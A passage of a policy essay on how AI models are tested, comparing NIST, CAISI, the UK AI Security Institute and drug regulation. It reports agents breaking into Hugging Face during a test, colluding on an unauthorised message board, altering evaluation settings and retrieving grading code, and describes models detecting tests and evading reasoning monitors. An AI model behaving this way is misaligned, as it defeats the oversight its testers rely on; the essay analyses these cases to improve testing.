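| Only organisations in the survey | $53.3 million | $15.9 million | $3.35 |
| Extended to other American organisations | $80.7 million | $15.9 million | $5.07 |

These estimates are uncertain. Only 93 respondents were in the United States, and almost all of them had used TREC's data, so people who found it useless are probably missing. NIST also commissioned the study. But the figures leave out any benefit to people who use search engines, which could easily be larger than the benefit to researchers. One shared collection was quite plausibly worth several times its cost when the alternative was for each team to build its own. Rowe and colleagues found no other organisation working on the problem.

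TREC mattered less once companies had more data than NIST did. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that TREC had "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had weakened since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with the search companies' own. NACA's wind tunnels had lost their lead over the manufacturers' tunnels in much the same way.

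### Twenty-six million hidden photographs

To test face recognition, NIST keeps the data and asks companies to send their software. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes a round in which 51 companies and one university submitted 203 programs. Developers sent compiled code, which NIST could run but not read, so they didn't have to reveal how their programs worked. NIST ran the programs on 26.6 million police photographs, of 12.3 million people, that the developers had never seen. Entry was free, and NIST published every result with the developer's name.

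A search program can miss a person who is in the database, or it can return a match for someone who isn't. Making it stricter reduces false matches but causes more misses, so NIST measured both. When searching among 12 million people, the best programs missed the right person about once in a thousand searches. Error rates had fallen about a hundredfold since 2010, and programs from at least 30 developers beat the best one from 2013. A police force could learn from these results that it should probably replace a five-year-old system.

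In December 2019 NIST also published a comparison of error rates across groups of people for nearly 200 face recognition programs (NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*). Many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A company has little reason to publish such results about its own product, and it can't easily test its competitors' products.

Although NIST could not take a program off the market, it influenced the industry because buyers could read its test results and developers knew they would.

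### Public testing of AI in late 2026

NIST applied the same approach to AI models in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), owners of unpublished data can supply a dataset and a task, and anyone can submit a model. NIST keeps the data hidden, runs the tests and publishes scores by name. It hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually but gives no dates.

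AITE is still very small. It began with results for one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST warns in its *AITE FAQ* that a model's scores on these tasks may not reliably predict how well it does on others. None of the three tasks shows whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or would deceive its operators. NIST is also working on measurement methods. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft guide, published in August, to help organisations design their own AI tests.

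A separate part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. It can't require a company to take part, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the government early access to unreleased models.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and release the results "as appropriate". In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relaying a story from *The Wall Street Journal*).

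*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes other problems at CAISI. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the center as well. CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Supporters think this could bring CAISI more attention and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

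Its budget is $10 million a year. That would pay for about 30 AI researchers at $335,000 each, the figure Stanford HAI gave for leading companies, and leave nothing for computers.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money, around $80 million a year. The British government set it up in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before their release, and it publishes a good deal of its research. But it depends on the companies' cooperation as much as CAISI does, because no British law requires them to hand over a model.

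The table brings these public testers together. The FDA figure is the estimate above, and TREC's is its total cost spread over 19 years.

| Tester | Money per year | Does it publish results? | Can it block a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | about $1.75 billion, mostly company fees | Yes, for approved drugs | Yes |
| TREC | about $1.5 million | Yes | No |
| NIST face recognition tests | – | Yes, by developer | No |
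| AITE | – | Yes, by model | No |
| CAISI | $10 million | Reportedly not since June 2026 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $80 million | Some | No |

### The unpublished framework

The main American plan for testing AI before release comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. If a model reaches a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first outside release, which goes to "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

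*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finished the details of the voluntary tests by its August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

More than a month later, the administration still had not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and got 132 pages. The AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus found little in them and gave the first page as typical in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration then refused to hand over the most important documents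 despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published hacking test would help attackers choose a model, and a developer could train a model on the questions. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The agency once put a backdoor in one of NIST's encryption standards. Its unexplained seeds for NIST's elliptic curves also caused years of suspicion, although they were almost certainly harmless.

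NIST's face recognition tests show that a test can be partly secret, since NIST kept the photographs hidden but made the method, the error rates and the developers' names public. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a different remedy for the hacking tests, which is to have government-sponsored research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. The security agencies would keep the final decision. This seems a sensible minimum, though it would reassure only people who trust those centres.

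### What METR found at OpenAI

The most informative AI investigation of 2026 came from outside government. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the non-profit that measured the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

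OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI reported that five agents had also run commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

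A standard test score would not have revealed this. METR had to work out what the agents were trying to do, which takes judgement and access to what they wrote. It also published its findings in the months when CAISI published nothing, so a private tester can sometimes be more open than a public one.

But METR became involved after the attack, and it has no legal power to demand a company's records, so a company with more to hide could refuse. The FDA doesn't have this problem, because a drug company that withholds its trial data can't sell the drug.

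### How cheap testing really is

CAISI's budget is about 0.015% of what companies spent on AI research in 2023, and the British institute's is about 0.12%. Public testers don't need to match company spending, as they would to train a leading model, because many useful tests cost very little. Running a thousand tasks ten times each, at $50 a run, would cost $500,000.

Rare failures are much more expensive to measure. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* has to run enough tasks without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%, which gives approximately:

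*n* ≈ 3/*p*

For a failure rate of one in a million, that means three million tasks without a failure. At $1 each they would cost $3 million, nearly a third of CAISI's yearly budget, and at $20 each they would cost $60 million. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a model that handles a billion tasks a day would fail a thousand times a day.

Testers can save money by looking for the situations where a failure is most likely. Car safety regulators, for example, run a car into a wall instead of driving it a million miles and waiting for an accident. This works well when engineers know what kinds of crashes people have, but less well for an AI model that can misbehave in ways nobody has thought of.

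Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Rozen reports. If OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't contain their own tests, a public tester with 30 people shouldn't expect to do so easily. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that an enlarged CAISI would need its own high-security computers.

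Access to a model can be harder to get than money. Early in 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that alarmed officials enough for the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to call in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure still couldn't use it, according to IFP, a Washington policy institute.

Access just before release may also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so the danger began before any customer was involved. Thirty days is also short compared with the ten months the FDA usually allows for a standard drug application. But if testing an AI model takes longer, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the tests are finished.

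Most tests that exist now are cheap, but the tests that would justify trusting a powerful model would cost more. They would also require access and staff that money alone won't provide.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing an AI model differs from testing a drug because the model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, found more signs that the model could detect evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

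Recognition makes testing harder in a way that more tests may not fix. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well when it does. The tester then sees failures only in the remaining tests, and needs about

*n* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*) × *p*)

If the model recognises 90% of tests, the tester needs ten times as many. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

NIST's main protection, hidden data, stops a developer from training a model on the answers. It doesn't stop a model from recognising a question as artificial, which a model can do even if it has never seen that question before. Hiding data also works only if the model can't find it. A face recognition program has no way to look for NIST's photographs, but the OpenAI agents searched for the grading code and found it.

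Closed models also pose a practical difficulty. NIST could run face recognition software on its own machines because companies were willing to send their software. An AI company may not want its most valuable model to leave its own computers. If the tester sends questions to the company's computers instead, the company can see the questions.

Testers might do better by using records of real tasks, so that a test looks like ordinary work, or by examining what happens inside the model when it answers. But Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't consider its own tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Public money is therefore better spent on inventing measurements than on running more copies of today's tests, and every tester, public or private, could use the results.

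### Who should do the testing

Private testers can pay more than a government agency, and their leaders don't change with the president's plans. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows how well private testing can work. American car insurers fund it, and they wanted honest results because they pay for accidents. In 2012 it introduced a crash test that the government didn't have, in which just the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven luxury cars tested did acceptably, and carmakers redesigned their frames.

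AI testers mostly have different customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and the British institute, but the worry about chosen testers is reasonable, because a tester that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

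An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned by lottery to a randomly selected group of factories. A common fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

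The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's intentions. But the result supports a system in which a public body licenses private testers and assigns them to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would similarly accredit testers and give them independent funding.

AI companies could pay for this through fees, as drug companies do. A fee of 0.1% of their 2023 spending on AI research would raise $65 million a year, more than six times CAISI's budget. Some might accept it, since OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News.

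### Who should decide

The case for keeping tests voluntary is stronger than it first appears, because companies may show more to a tester that can't punish them, and nobody yet knows what a legal test of AI safety should measure. By contrast, a 1948 British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis showed how to run a randomised drug trial, 14 years before the United States required evidence that drugs work. If Congress set a pass mark for AI now, companies might build models to pass the test rather than to be safe.

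But a voluntary system depends on companies still taking part when a test threatens an important product. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not explained how it would check that they did it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding rules that would require risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would apply earlier in development than drug law, which controls human trials and sales but not the chemistry that comes before them. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, which is a good argument for regulating that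 early.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. That risk exists whatever Amodei's motives are. If testing a model costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting models well behind the frontier or by paying for smaller companies' tests.

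Other critics think Anthropic is asking for too little. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

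The court requirement matters because it determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the draft bill, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, so a model with ambiguous test results would go on sale. A drug with ambiguous results stays off the market, because the company has to show that it works. Ambiguous results will be common for AI models because the tests are so uncertain. If a model hid its behaviour during tests, the government would also have no evidence to present in court.

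Requiring AI companies to prove that their models are safe, as drug companies must, would have the opposite problem. Perhaps no company could honestly do this for a frontier model with today's methods, in which case the rule would amount to the general pause that Amodei opposes. A law could start with duties that are easier to check, requiring companies to give testers access during development, keep records of what their agents do, and report break-ins promptly. A regulator can check whether a company has done these things without first working out how to measure a model's safety, and could delay a release until the company has done them.
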